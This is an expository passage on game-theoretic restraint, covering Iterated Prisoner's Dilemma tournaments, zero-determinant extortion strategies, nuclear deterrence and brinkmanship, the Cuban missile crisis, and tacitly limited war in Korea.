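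Generous Tit for Tat avoids most of this damage by cooperating after some of the opponent's defections, but if it does so too often, the opponent can gain by defecting. Suppose it forgives a defection with probability q, and a patient opponent defects once before returning to cooperation. The opponent gains 2 points at once. In the next round it gets 0 instead of 3 if Generous Tit for Tat retaliates, an expected loss of 3(1 − q). The opponent therefore has no net gain from defecting as long as q is at most 1/3. If q is 1/3 and 1% of moves are flipped, two Generous Tit for Tat players cooperate in about 97% of rounds and average about 2.97 points per round.

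How much forgiveness is safe also depends on who else is playing. Axelrod found that Tit for Two Tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, would have won his first tournament if anyone had entered it. The biologist John Maynard Smith entered it in the second, and it came 24th. One of its opponents, Tester, looked for programs that tolerated isolated defections and then defected against them every other round. Tester came only 46th, so exploiting forgiving programs did not earn it a good overall score.

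When Knight and colleagues flipped 1% of moves in the second tournament, average cooperation fell from 75% to 65% and the ranking changed a great deal. Borufsen's program came tenth, ahead of Tit for Tat. The new winner cooperated in 61% of its moves, and Tit for Tat in 70%. The test was somewhat unfair, as Knight and colleagues acknowledge, because many entrants would probably have written more forgiving programs if they had expected noise.

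### Tougher opponents

The most successful strategies in recent tournaments were trained by computer. Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, had computers improve strategies by trial and error against more than 170 opponents. All the trained strategies won standard tournaments against the rest of the collection. Their training had included many of those opponents, an advantage that Axelrod's entrants lacked.

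Knight and colleagues included such strategies in a field of 272, the original 63 plus 209 newer ones. Trained strategies took 11 of the top 16 places, including the first two. The leaders cooperated with each other and exploited weaker opponents. Omega Tit for Tat, a version of Tit for Tat that can break out of alternating retaliation, came third. The best of the original entries, Borufsen's, came 16th.

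Even in this field, restraint did well if it was selective. The winner cooperated in 76% of its moves, compared with the field's average of 63%. It lost little by not following Axelrod's advice against being clever, because it could tell which opponents would retaliate.

Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, looked for patterns across many fields. They drew groups of between 3 and 195 strategies at random from a collection of 195 and ran 45,600 tournaments, some with noise and some with a random ending. No strategy did well in all of them. From the winners' behavior they drew five pieces of advice:

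- Be nice if there is no noise or the matches are long.
- Retaliate readily in short matches, and be generous when there is noise.
- Be a little envious.
- Be clever.
- Adapt to the other players.

Being "a little envious" means exploiting some opponents. Glynatsi and colleagues measured how closely each winner resembled a strategy designed to extort points from everyone, and found some resemblance, but not a close one. They suggest that the winners exploited weak opponents and cooperated with strong ones, as trained strategies had done in earlier matches. They did not record the individual matches in their own tournaments, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

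In most types of tournament, winners cooperated about as often as the average player in their field. This may help explain Tit for Tat's early success, since copying its opponents brings its cooperation rate close to the field's. The finding is less useful as advice, because a player who matched the average by cooperating with the wrong opponents would do badly.

A program that exploits weak opponents does well only while those opponents survive. Axelrod simulated a series of tournaments in which programs multiplied or dwindled according to their scores. A program by Paul Harrington, the only one in the top 15 that was not nice, spread at first along with Tit for Tat. As its victims disappeared, it declined and eventually died out. Because victims don't disappear during a single tournament, its results make exploitation look more successful than it would be over time.

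### Forcing the other player's score

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found a more systematic way to exploit an opponent. One player can choose a rule that fixes a linear relation between the two players' average scores, whatever the other player does. Press and Dyson call these rules zero-determinant strategies because their proof sets a determinant to zero.

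Suppose A wants to earn three times as much as B, counting only points above the 1 point per round that each gets from mutual defection. In each round, A cooperates with the probability that the last column gives for the previous round's outcome.

| Last round | A's and B's points | (A's points − 1) − 3 × (B's points − 1) | Chance that A cooperates next |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperated** | 3, 3 | −4 | 22/26 |
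| **Only B defected** | 0, 5 | −13 | 13/26 |
| **Only A defected** | 5, 0 | 7 | 7/26 |
| **Both defected** | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |

After both cooperate, A's chance of cooperating falls from 1 to 22/26, a change of -4/26. After A alone defects, it rises from 0 to 7/26. In every row, the change equals the number in the third column divided by 26. A's rate of cooperation cannot keep rising or falling forever, so over a long match these changes must average out to zero. The third column must then also average zero, which means that A's average score exceeds 1 point a round by three times as much as B's does.

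B can escape this relation only by ending the match. If B always defects, both players average 1 point. If B always cooperates, B averages about 1.91 and A about 3.73, which is more than the 3 points each would earn from mutual cooperation. For every point B gains, A gains three, so if B cares only about its own points, it does best to cooperate in every round. Press and Dyson call this extortion.

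B may do better by refusing if A might change its strategy in response. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. B loses points now by refusing but may persuade A to demand less. If A's strategy is fixed, refusing only hurts B.

Tit for Tat is the fair member of this family, with a factor of 1 instead of 3. It makes the two players' average scores equal in a very long match, where being five points behind hardly matters. Generous zero-determinant strategies use the 3 points of mutual cooperation as their baseline instead of the 1 point of mutual defection. If cooperation is incomplete, the generous player bears more of the loss. With a factor of 2, for example, the generous player averages 2 when the opponent averages 2.5.

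Generous strategies did better than extortionate ones in the tournaments. Knight and colleagues added a set of strategies, including several zero-determinant ones, to Axelrod's second field, and a generous zero-determinant strategy with a factor of 2 came first. Borufsen's program was second, Generous Tit for Tat third and Tit for Tat fourth. Glynatsi and colleagues think extortionate strategies do badly because they try to exploit every opponent and cannot settle into cooperation with strong ones.

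Extortion can work on people, however. In *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2015), volunteers played against computer programs, some extortionate and some generous. The volunteers cooperated equally often with both kinds, and more as the match went on. As a result, the extortionate programs earned more than the generous ones, and half of them earned more than mutual cooperation would have given them. In other experiments, though, people defected against an extortioner even when this lowered their own payoffs. A sense of fairness can therefore protect people from extortion, but not reliably.

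### What spreads in a population

Extortion does worse as more players copy it, because two extortioners who meet hold each other to 1 point a round. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, simulated populations whose members tend to copy whoever scores well and occasionally try something new. With their settings, extortion stayed common only in very small populations, of about ten or fewer.

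Small populations favor extortion because a player can do well in them by lowering others' scores. With only two players, all that matters is having the higher score, so the contest is close to zero-sum. In a large population, a player gains little by lowering one opponent's score and may lose a lot by forgoing cooperation with everyone else.

Extortioners can still help cooperation emerge in a large population. In a population of permanent defectors, they do as well as the defectors, so they can replace the defectors by chance. More cooperative strategies can then spread, such as Win-Stay, Lose-Shift, which repeats its last move after earning 3 or 5 points and switches after earning 0 or 1.

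Hilbe and colleagues found one setting in which extortion lasts. When players come from two separate populations, such as a host species and the microbes living inside it, extortioners never play each other. To last, they must also avoid switching to constant defection once their partners have learned to cooperate. The population that evolves more slowly can do this because the faster one adapts to it first. In one simulation, slow-evolving hosts received more than 90% of the gains from cooperation. Slow adaptation worked as a commitment, much like running a fixed strategy.

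Within a single population, evolution tends to favor generosity. Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, started simulated populations of 100 with extortionate strategies and allowed only zero-determinant strategies to arise. The populations moved towards generous strategies. When they allowed any strategy that depends only on the previous round, populations larger than a handful spent over 100 times as long near the most durable generous strategies as expected by chance.

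Stewart and Plotkin calculated how generous a strategy can be and still last under weak selection, where differences in score only slightly affect who gets copied. In a population of 100, when cooperation falls short, the opponent must lose at least about 51% as much as the generous player. Otherwise, selection can favor a strategy that exploits the generosity.

Cooperation can also evolve among strategies trained only to earn points. *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms* (Knight, Harper and colleagues, 2018) compared 164 strategies in evolving populations. Strategies trained to maximize their total payoff were the best at invading, while those best at resisting invasion used a "handshake", an opening series of moves by which they recognized their own kind. A handshake makes restraint safer because it lets a strategy cooperate only with partners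 that will cooperate in return.

### Partners and rivals

Game theorists now sort many of these strategies into partners and rivals. A partner aims for mutual cooperation and ensures that no opponent can do better against it than by cooperating fully. A rival ensures that its opponent never ends up with more points than it has. Generous Tit for Tat is a partner, and permanent defection and extortion are rivals. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues, 2024) identifies which strategies that react to an opponent's last few moves are partners. These partners can sustain cooperation even with an opponent who remembers more moves.

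In a match of limited expected length, no strategy can be both a partner and a rival. A partner must be willing to cooperate first, and an opponent who defects in that round and every later one stays ahead. A rival cannot take this risk, so two rivals never begin to cooperate. In an endless match, where an early loss does not affect the long-run average, Tit for Tat is both, but noise disrupts cooperation between two Tit for Tat players. Murase and Baek (2020), in *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*, searched exhaustively for other strategies that are both. They found one that can recover from mistakes, named CAPRI after its rules: cooperate, accept, punish, recover, and defect otherwise. It did well in simulated evolution under a wide range of conditions.

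Murase and Baek note that partners do well in large populations, while rivals do well in head-to-head matches. Axelrod's tournaments favored partners because each program's score was its total across a field in which most programs returned cooperation. A player seeking a high total can accept a small loss to one opponent if it gains more with others. A state with a single dangerous enemy can't offset a betrayal with gains from many other players. Its restraint depends on whether that enemy will reciprocate, and on whether either side cares more about its own losses than about coming out ahead.

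## Why did nuclear-armed rivals hold back from attacking each other?

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each faced one enemy that could destroy it. They never fought an all-out war, although John von Neumann thought one was inevitable and that the United States would do better to attack first, as *Explaining the Long Peace* (Zagare, 2018) recounts. The usual explanation for their restraint is mutual assured destruction, a condition in which each side has a second-strike capability, meaning it can devastate the other even after absorbing a full nuclear attack.

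Equal arsenals don't deter an attack if striking first can stop the other side from retaliating. Schelling compares an unstable balance to a gunfight in a Western, where either man can kill the other, so each has a reason to draw first. If both were sure to live long enough to shoot back with steady aim, neither would gain by drawing first.

### Counting what survives

Suppose A has 200 warheads and B destroys 90% of them in a surprise attack, leaving 20. If a quarter of those fail, 15 reach B's cities. Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, cites an estimate that one 20-kiloton bomb would kill 40,000 people in a sparsely populated city without civil defense. At that rate, A's 15 warheads would kill 600,000 people, and many Cold War warheads were far more powerful than 20 kilotons. Even after destroying nearly all of A's weapons,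 B would lose more than almost any prize could be worth.

Experts disagree about how much retaliation is enough. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* (Press, 2023) describes optimists, who think a small chance of losing a couple of cities will stop most attackers, and pessimists, who want near-certain retaliation on a much larger scale because deterrence also has to work on an enraged or desperate enemy. Nearly all nuclear-armed governments have sided with the pessimists when building their forces. Payne (2016) cites two proposals for an adequate American force, one of 311 weapons and one of 400 to 500.

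Deterrence depends on how many weapons would survive an attack. Schelling notes that 200 bombers safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 with a 10% chance of survival. He also calculates how many missiles an attacker would need to leave the defender with only 100, if each attacking missile has a 50% chance of destroying its target.

| Defender's missiles | Share the attacker must destroy | Missiles the attacker needs |
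|---|---|---|
| **200** | 1/2 | 200 |
| **400** | 3/4 | 800 |
| **800** | 7/8 | 2,400 |

With 200 missiles each, either side could just about manage a disarming first strike, but with 800 each, it would need three times as many missiles as it has. Larger arsenals on both sides can therefore be safer than smaller ones, which counts against the view that disarmament always reduces the danger. However, the calculation assumes one warhead per missile. A missile with several warheads can threaten several targets, which helps whoever fires first. Press argues that better accuracy and sensors are now making retaliatory forces easier to destroy.

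### Why both sides have to stay vulnerable

If A builds a shield that protects its cities completely, B's retaliation can no longer restrain A, so B has to worry about a first strike. B may then launch its missiles at the first sign of trouble, before it loses them. If the shield turns out to let some missiles through, A may be worse off than it was without the shield.

Schelling reasoned that a weapon that can only kill civilians gives its owner no reason to strike first, so he called it profoundly defensive. A weapon accurate enough to destroy missiles is more tempting to use early. He wanted the US Navy to keep looking for ways to detect submarines, in case the Soviets found one, but he hoped none existed. He also concluded that protecting missiles made the balance more stable, while protecting cities could upset it. He compared the arrangement to the old practice of exchanging hostages,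 with each side's population in the other's hands.

### A punishment that comes only once

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who answers betrayal with permanent defection is also doing what is best for itself from then on. But a nuclear war may leave no later rounds to protect. Once B has destroyed A's cities, retaliation will not bring them back and may provoke B to fire its remaining weapons. If A's government cares only about what happens next, it might prefer not to retaliate. The threat of retaliation would then fail the test of subgame perfection, because A would not want to carry it out.

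Zagare shows that peace can be rational even in a game played only once. He considers two states that each prefer winning to the status quo, the status quo to fighting, and fighting to losing. These are the preferences of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both attack if neither can respond to the other's move. But if a state that has held back can respond to an attack, it will fight, because it prefers fighting to losing. An attack therefore leads to war instead of victory, and both states do better by keeping the peace.

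The credibility of a threat to retaliate depends on whether a devastated country would rather fight on than submit. An attacker can't safely assume it would submit, since angry survivors or officers with standing orders might fire anyway. If a successful attack is worth 1 to the attacker and retaliation would do it 100 times as much harm, a 1% chance of retaliation reduces the expected gain to zero.

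Threats over smaller stakes are much harder to believe. The Soviet Union might well have doubted that an American president would risk New York to keep West Berlin. Schelling's first answer was commitment, which means giving up the freedom to back down. In *The Art of Commitment*, another chapter of *Arms and Influence*, he gives the example of a soldier who burns the bridge behind him. The enemy then knows that the soldier can't retreat and will have to fight if attacked. American troops in Europe served a similar purpose, because a Soviet attack would have involved them from the start and made it very difficult for the United States to stay out.

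A complete commitment to nuclear war is dangerous and hard to believe. In 1959 Khrushchev told Averell Harriman, an American diplomat, that if the United States sent tanks to defend its position in Berlin, Soviet rockets would "fly automatically". Schelling suspected that Khrushchev then had no rockets that could reach Washington.

### Competing in risk

Schelling's second answer was the "threat that leaves something to chance." If a passenger in a rowing boat threatens to drown everyone unless a companion rows, the companion probably won't believe it. But the passenger can stand up and rock the boat, which could capsize it without anyone deciding to drown, and the companion can end the danger by rowing. In the same way, a government that would never choose nuclear war might send troops into a disputed area, knowing that the situation could escalate beyond its control. Schelling called this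 brinkmanship, and pictured the brink as a slope that gets steeper and more slippery, where either side may fall and drag the other down.

The underlying game is Chicken, named after a contest in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. The payoffs below are invented for illustration, with A's listed first.

| | B yields | B holds firm |
|---|---|---|
| **A yields** | 0, 0 | −10, 10 |
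| **A holds firm** | 10, −10 | −190, −190 |

In the game of Chicken, unlike the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player's worst outcome comes when neither yields. Yielding is the best response to an opponent who is certain to hold firm, so each side tries to look certain. Neither would choose disaster, but either might accept a small chance of it in order to win. Suppose A's payoff is 10 for winning, −10 for yielding and −190 for disaster. If A could win by running a 5% risk of disaster, its expected payoff would be 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 190 = 0, which is better than yielding.

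Powell defines a state's resolve as the highest risk of disaster it would run if it were sure to prevail by doing so. If winning is worth w, yielding costs s and disaster costs d, then

resolve = (w + s) / (w + d).

A's resolve is 20/200, or 10%. Suppose B cares more about the dispute, gaining 30 if it wins and losing 25 if it yields. B's resolve is then 55/220, or 25%. If both sides know these figures, A yields at once because B would outlast it. A crisis occurs only when the sides are uncertain about each other's resolve, and each thinks the other may be the first to find the danger too great.

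Powell treats such a crisis as an auction in which the bids are risks, and both sides run the risk until one of them quits. In his main example, each state thinks there is a 50% chance that the other's resolve, the highest risk it would accept, is 10% or less. A state whose own resolve is 10% then runs a risk of only about 1.5%. It stops well short of its limit because holding on longer makes disaster more likely and still doesn't guarantee that the other side will yield. Leaders in Powell's model raise the risk reluctantly, because they dislike the alternative even more, though some critics have taken brinkmanship to mean that leaders are eager to take risks.

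### Attacking out of fear

War could also begin between two sides that both want peace. Schelling imagines a householder with a gun who goes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to. Schelling calls the same problem between states the reciprocal fear of surprise attack and illustrates it with these payoffs.

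| | B waits | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 1, 1 | −0.5, 0.5 |
| **A attacks** | 0.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

Peace is the best outcome for both sides, so each does best to wait if it expects the other to wait. But if one side thinks there is more than a 50% chance that the other will attack, it does better by attacking too. The greater the advantage of surprise, the lower this threshold. If a surprise attack is worth 0.9 to the attacker and −0.9 to the victim, the threshold is 10%. A second-strike capability makes surprise less valuable, so a false alarm or an angry speech is less likely to start a war.

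Schelling found that the fears do not feed on each other among calm, well-informed players, though he had expected them to. If both sides know that each has a 20% chance of attacking by mistake, that risk is too low to justify an attack under the payoffs in the table, so neither has reason to fear that the other will attack out of fear. Among nervous people, one side's nerves can make the other more nervous. Warning systems can have a similar effect. A government that expects an attack may launch on weaker evidence, which makes it more likely to mistake a flock of seagulls for bombers and gives its enemy more to fear.

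Baliga and Sjöström (2017) note in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* that in a game driven by fear, each side becomes more aggressive when it expects aggression, so reassuring messages can prevent war. In Chicken, expecting aggression makes each side more cautious, so toughness can work. In their model, a very high cost of war produces Chicken, while a low cost combined with a large advantage from moving first produces the game of fear. Secure nuclear forces should therefore make fear less of a problem but leave more room for brinkmanship.

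### Cuba, October 1962

In 1962 the Soviet Union secretly began installing about 40 nuclear missiles in Cuba, some with the range to hit most large American cities. An American spy plane photographed the sites on October 14. According to Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023) in *We haven't got but one more day*, President Kennedy's advisers at first considered only air strikes or an invasion. An attack was risky even though the United States had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union. The military chiefs admitted that air strikes might miss some of the missiles, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, and the CIA thought some were ready to fire. On October 20 the advisers voted 11 to 6 for a naval blockade.

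The blockade put pressure on Khrushchev and left the next move to him. The Soviet ships carrying the longer-range missiles stopped or turned back. The Americans did not know that the Soviet leadership had already decided on October 22 not to let the crisis lead to war, or that by October 25 it was willing to remove the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba.

Dixit and colleagues think that Kennedy's restraint, along with an American newspaper column suggesting a trade, encouraged Khrushchev to ask for more. The US Navy had let a tanker through and given a freighter only a quick search. On October 26 Khrushchev privately offered to withdraw his missiles in return for an American promise not to invade Cuba. The next day he publicly demanded that the United States also remove its missiles from Turkey.

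October 27 was the most dangerous day of the Cuban missile crisis. Soviet forces shot down an American spy plane over Cuba, and Kennedy's advisers planned an air strike for early the next week. Another spy plane strayed over Siberia, and the American fighters sent from Alaska to protect it carried nuclear missiles, as Blanton reports in *The Cuban Missile Crisis Just Isn’t What It Used to Be*. Vasily Arkhipov, an officer on a Soviet submarine, vetoed a nuclear attack on American ships. That same day, Kennedy's brother Robert secretly promised the Soviet ambassador that the United States would remove its missiles from Turkey if nobody announced it, according to Duck of Minerva's *On the Legitimating Effects of Brinksmanship* (2022). Khrushchev agreed on October 28 to withdraw the Soviet missiles from Cuba.

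Much of this fits Schelling's account. Powell cites the historian Marc Trachtenberg, who found that leading American officials thought war could start without anyone choosing it, accepted some of that risk and deliberately used it to influence the Soviets. The Belfer Center's *Plokhy’s New Cuban Missile Crisis Book Offers Glimpse Into the Minds* quotes Kennedy's estimate that the odds of nuclear war were "between one out of three and even". If he meant it, he tolerated a far greater risk than the 1.5% in Powell's example.

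Other parts fit badly. Both sides made concessions, whereas a simple game of Chicken ends with one side giving way. Steven Brams, a political scientist, argues in Plus Magazine that a different game describes the two sides' preferences better, and Zagare (2014) judges Schelling's explanation inconsistent with what most historians think happened. Some of the danger also didn't help either side bargain, because a risk can't persuade leaders to back down if they don't know about it. Blanton notes that the highest officials were mostly unaware of the places where fighting might have begun by accident.

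### Luck, taboo and contentment

Nautilus' *Why Hasn't the World Been Destroyed in a Nuclear War Yet* quotes former Secretary of State Dean Acheson as saying that "plain dumb luck" got the world through the Cuban missile crisis. He may have been partly right. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, and the 77 years since then are only one sample. If the chance of nuclear war had been 3% every year, the probability of getting through all 77 years without one would have been about 10%. At 1% a year it would have been 46%, and at 0.1% it would have been 93%. The record is evidence against a very high risk, but it can't show whether the annual risk was closer to 1% or 0.1%.

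Luck and deterrence can both be part of the explanation. Brinkmanship works by creating a real danger, so some narrow escapes should be expected when states rely on it. If each of ten crises carried Powell's 1.5% risk, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 14%. Deterrence can explain why leaders entered few such crises and tried to get out of them, while luck helps explain why none of the accidents set off a war. Richard Betts, a political scientist quoted by Powell, warns that the peaceful outcome looks inevitable only in hindsight.

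Trachtenberg has also challenged the idea that wars easily slip out of leaders' control. Hymans (2023), in *RJISSF Policy Roundtable II-5*, summarizes Trachtenberg's argument that there is little evidence of this even for 1914, the standard example. If Trachtenberg is right, accidental war may be less likely than Schelling thought. The threat of it could still restrain leaders, because it depends on their believing that they might lose control of events, and in 1962 they did believe this.

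Another possible explanation is a nuclear taboo, a shared sense that using these weapons is wrong or unthinkable whatever the military advantage. It helps explain why the United States did not use them in Korea or Vietnam, where its opponents on the battlefield had none. But fear of a Soviet response may also explain that restraint, because the Soviet Union supported the other side in both wars. In 1962 any taboo was weak in Moscow. Dixit and colleagues report that the Soviet leadership twice drafted orders allowing its commander in Cuba to use short-range nuclear weapons against an invasion, although it canceled both before sending them. The taboo may have grown stronger since then, as more years passed without nuclear use.

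Perhaps the rivals had too little to fight about. Each side accepted the other's control of half of Europe, which could mean that both were content. Baliga and Sjöström suggest instead that each side accepted this because the other had troops there who could not retreat without disgrace, so a challenge would probably have meant war. Newer evidence is also ambiguous. Defense Priorities, an American think tank, points out that Russia has not attacked any country under US protection during its war in Ukraine. Fear of escalation would explain this, but so would a lack of spare troops or of any wish to attack.

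### Did the rivals want less?

Powell's formula shows how a state can become more restrained while wanting the prize just as much. A state that values winning at 10, and loses 10 by yielding, will accept up to a 10% risk of disaster if disaster means a loss of 190. If the loss from disaster is 1,990, it will accept at most a 1% risk.

In 1962, Khrushchev planned to finish installing the missiles in Cuba by mid-November, then travel to New York and use them as leverage to demand a settlement over Berlin. Even after his government had decided to avoid war, it agreed to "look around" for better terms than the ones it was ready to accept. Soviet leaders restrained their actions under threat, but they were still trying to get as much as they safely could. They also continued to pursue military power after the withdrawal from Cuba, and over the following decade the Soviet Union built enough long-range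 missiles to match the American force.

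## How do enemies already at war keep it limited?

The United States and the Soviet Union avoided all-out war, but their pilots fought each other over North Korea from late 1950 until 1953. The Korean War was a limited war, one in which the sides leave usable weapons, targets or territory out of the fighting. No treaty set its limits, and the enemies held no truce talks for the first year. Schelling explained in "Bargaining, Communication, and Limited War", a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, that enemies who can't negotiate may still settle on a limit if each expects the other to recognize it.

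### Agreeing without talking

Schelling tested the idea by putting puzzles to an informal sample of people. In one, two people have to meet in New York on a given day without having agreed on a place or a time. A majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly everyone chose noon. In another, two people each divide $100 into two piles and win only if their piles match. Of 41 people, 36 made two piles of $50.

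Schelling called such answers focal points. People choose a focal point because they expect others to choose it, usually because it stands out. When people had to meet a partner on a map with one house and many crossroads, most went to the house, but when the map had many houses and one crossroads, most went to the crossroads.

Focal points also work when the players want different things. In one game, A gets $3 and B gets $2 if both choose heads, the prizes are reversed if both choose tails, and neither gets anything if they differ. Sixteen of the 22 people playing A chose heads, and so did 15 of the 22 playing B, so most of the Bs were willing to settle for the smaller prize. But the convention of putting heads first didn't help much, since random pairs from this sample would have matched 58% of the time, compared with 50% if everyone had tossed a coin.

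Adversaries can settle on a limit more easily when one boundary stands out. Schelling asked people to imagine commanding one of two armies that each wanted as much land as possible without a fight. Each commander had to draw a line for the troops to occupy, and the armies would clash if the lines overlapped or left a gap. The map showed roads, buildings and a single river. On each side, 14 people drew their line exactly along the river. The other 15 people drew 14 different lines, so hardly any of them could have avoided a battle with each other.

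The way a problem is presented can change its focal point. When Schelling asked people with incomes of $100 and $150 to share a tax of $25, 12 of 16 split it in proportion to income, $10 and $15. When he added details about family size and spending habits, most people split it equally. A negotiator who decides which facts are considered may therefore gain a large advantage before bargaining begins.

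The folk theorems don't explain how players come to expect one of many possible equilibria, and focal points offer an answer. However, the samples for Schelling's puzzles were small, and his players could lose only an imaginary prize. He thought that restraint in Korea and in the use of poison gas was better evidence than the puzzles that wars can stay limited. The puzzles were more useful for predicting which limits enemies would settle on.

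### Why sharp lines hold

A side that retreats to a river can expect the enemy to believe that it will make a stand there. If it retreats a kilometre past the river, the enemy has no reason to think that it will stop after two. Schelling saw the same thing in ordinary bargaining, where someone who lowers a demand from 60% to 50% can hold firm, but someone who lowers it to 49% appears likely to keep conceding.

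Without talks, enemies can settle on limits of kind more easily than limits of degree. "No gas" is clear, while "some gas" leaves open how much, where and against whom. The line between nuclear and other weapons was similarly clear in Korea, whereas a rule allowing only small atomic bombs would have been much harder to establish. When the United States helped the French in Indochina, it supplied equipment but no troops. If it had sent some ground troops, it would have had no obvious number at which to stop.

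A clear limit can hold even if it is unfair to one side, because if either side breaks it, the enemies may not find another before the war widens. Even a side that cares only about its own gain will respect the limit as long as the risk of a wider war outweighs what it would gain by crossing it.

Schelling advised governments to prepare for this before a war by protecting their lines of communication and considering who could mediate. But he recognized that a government might refuse in order to deter its enemy. If the Soviet Union thought that America would retaliate only when it expected the war to stay limited, it could deter America by making limits look impossible. Even then, a statement from one side could help without a reply. If a parachutist remarks that he would head for the highest hill if he ever got lost, his companion will know to look for him there, even if the companion dislikes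 climbing.

Robert Osgood, in *Limited War* (1957), stressed that governments have to limit what they are fighting for, since an enemy facing destruction has little reason to hold back. Morton Halperin, in *Limited War in the Nuclear Age* (1963), distinguished wars that expand step by step from wars that suddenly become an all-out nuclear exchange. A boundary such as a river can help stop step-by-step expansion, but it does little to reassure a government that fears a surprise attack on its missiles.

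### What the two sides spared in Korea

During the Korean War, the United States and its allies, fighting under a United Nations command, destroyed most of North Korea's cities from the air. But American bombers had orders not to attack the enemy fighters' airfields just across the Yalu River in China, though some American fighter pilots crossed the river anyway in pursuit. The United States also moved atomic bombs to the Pacific in 1951 but never used them. The Communist side made no serious air attack on American bases in Japan or on the port of Pusan, which handled most of the UN's supplies. The war was limited in the sense that both sides held back in these ways, but it still killed well over a million people.

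Schelling thought Korea's geography helped keep the war there limited. Korea has sea on three sides and a river along most of its northern border. The 38th parallel, which had divided North from South before the war, was a natural place for a stalemate. The main alternative was the narrow "waist" farther north, where either army could have stopped without seeming likely to keep moving.

These limits took time to settle. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) says American deterrence failed twice in Korea, first when the North invaded in June 1950 and again when China entered the war. China entered after UN troops had crossed the 38th parallel in October and overrun most of the North. It sent a huge army and called its soldiers volunteers. As the political scientist Dan Reiter points out in Goddard's *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* (2020), a force small enough to hide would have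 been too small to drive the Americans back.

The Soviet Union had more reason to hide its role in the Korean War. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Russians in MiG Alley*, Stalin had promised Mao he would handle the air war, but he had backed out by October 10 because he feared American bombers and didn't want to give the United States a pretext for a nuclear attack. He later sent fighter units, but he pulled Soviet advisers out of North Korean divisions in case the enemy captured one.

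Washington soon learned of the Soviet Union's secret role in the Korean air war. *Keeping the Adversary's Secrets Secret* (Winter-Levy, 2019) describes American intelligence memos from late 1951 and early 1952 that reported a "de facto air war" with the Soviet Union. The CIA estimated that up to 30,000 Russians were involved, with more than 150 aircraft flying combat missions every day. Later estimates for the whole war, which include anti-aircraft crews, range from 40,000 to 70,000. Soviet records credit these forces with destroying 1,097 enemy aircraft, though such wartime claims are usually too high.

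The American government could have embarrassed Moscow by announcing that Russians were shooting down American pilots, but it kept quiet. The political scientist Austin Carson calls this "tacit collusion" in *Facing Off and Saving Face* (2015), which draws on newly released records. He thinks both governments feared that the American public would demand retaliation if it found out. Silence also let each government see that the other wanted to keep the war small.

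Carson's account adds to Schelling's by explaining how a limit can survive a violation. The Soviet Union had crossed the sharp line between helping an ally and fighting the Americans directly, but the line remained useful because neither side admitted that anyone had crossed it. Carson acknowledges in an interview, E-International Relations' *Austin Carson* (2019), that a government that expects its rival to keep its secret may be more willing to intervene in the first place.

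Carson's book *Secret Wars* examines 16 foreign interventions in four wars, and his explanation fits 12 of the interventions. John Schuessler, another contributor to the roundtable that Goddard introduced, suspects that the great powers showed restraint in large part because they could tolerate losing these wars and so had little reason to risk a bigger one. He doubts that the United States and China would show the same restraint in a war over Taiwan.

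### How a limited war gets started

If both sides can foresee a damaging stalemate, it's not obvious why either would start one. In *Explaining Limited Conflicts*, Kilgour and Zagare (2007) study a game in which a challenger can keep the status quo or make a demand. If it makes a demand, the defender can give in, fight back at the same level, or escalate. If the defender fights back at the same level, the challenger can leave the conflict there or escalate, and the defender can escalate in response.

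Kilgour and Zagare assume that each side would rather keep the status quo than fight a limited conflict, and would rather fight a limited conflict than an all-out one. When the players know each other's preferences, no limited conflict occurs, because the challenger makes its demand if it expects the defender to give in and keeps the status quo if it expects the defender to fight back.

A limited conflict is most likely when the challenger thinks the defender will probably give in rather than fight at the lower level, and turns out to be wrong. The challenger then does not escalate because it believes the defender would respond in kind, leading to all-out war. Kilgour and Zagare's examples include the Korean crisis of 1950, the Cuban missile crisis and the Gulf War.

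Their result does not cover a challenger that prefers a limited war to peace. Prussia wanted such a war with Austria in 1866 and won it in seven weeks. Bismarck then offered Austria generous terms, against his generals' advice, partly because France might have joined in to protect Austria and made the war larger.

### Safe from the big war, free to fight a small one

Secure second-strike forces make nuclear war less likely, but they may also make other wars look safer. Strategists call this the stability–instability paradox. S. Paul Kapur, in *India and Pakistan's Unstable Peace* (2005), credits Glenn Snyder with the original discussion of it in 1965. Stability here means that the leaders involved see little chance of a conventional war turning nuclear. If they think that chance is negligible, fear of nuclear war will not deter them from fighting a conventional one.

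Robert Powell's *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (2015) adds a choice about how much force to use. More force improves a state's chance of winning the dispute but also raises the risk of nuclear war. In an invented example of this tradeoff, the attacker values a border district at 10 and would lose 1,000 in a nuclear war.

| | Chance of taking the district | Risk of nuclear war | Expected value, roughly |
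|---|---|---|---|
| **Small raid** | 40% | 0.1% | 3 |
| **Full offensive, stable balance** | 80% | 0.2% | 6 |
| **Full offensive, unstable balance** | 80% | 1% | −2 |

The attacker launches the full offensive if the nuclear balance is stable, as the paradox predicts, but launches only the raid if the balance is unstable. Powell finds that a sharper trade-off between power and risk makes large conventional wars less likely and small ones more likely. He also finds that a challenger uses less force when the defender is more likely to be the more determined side.

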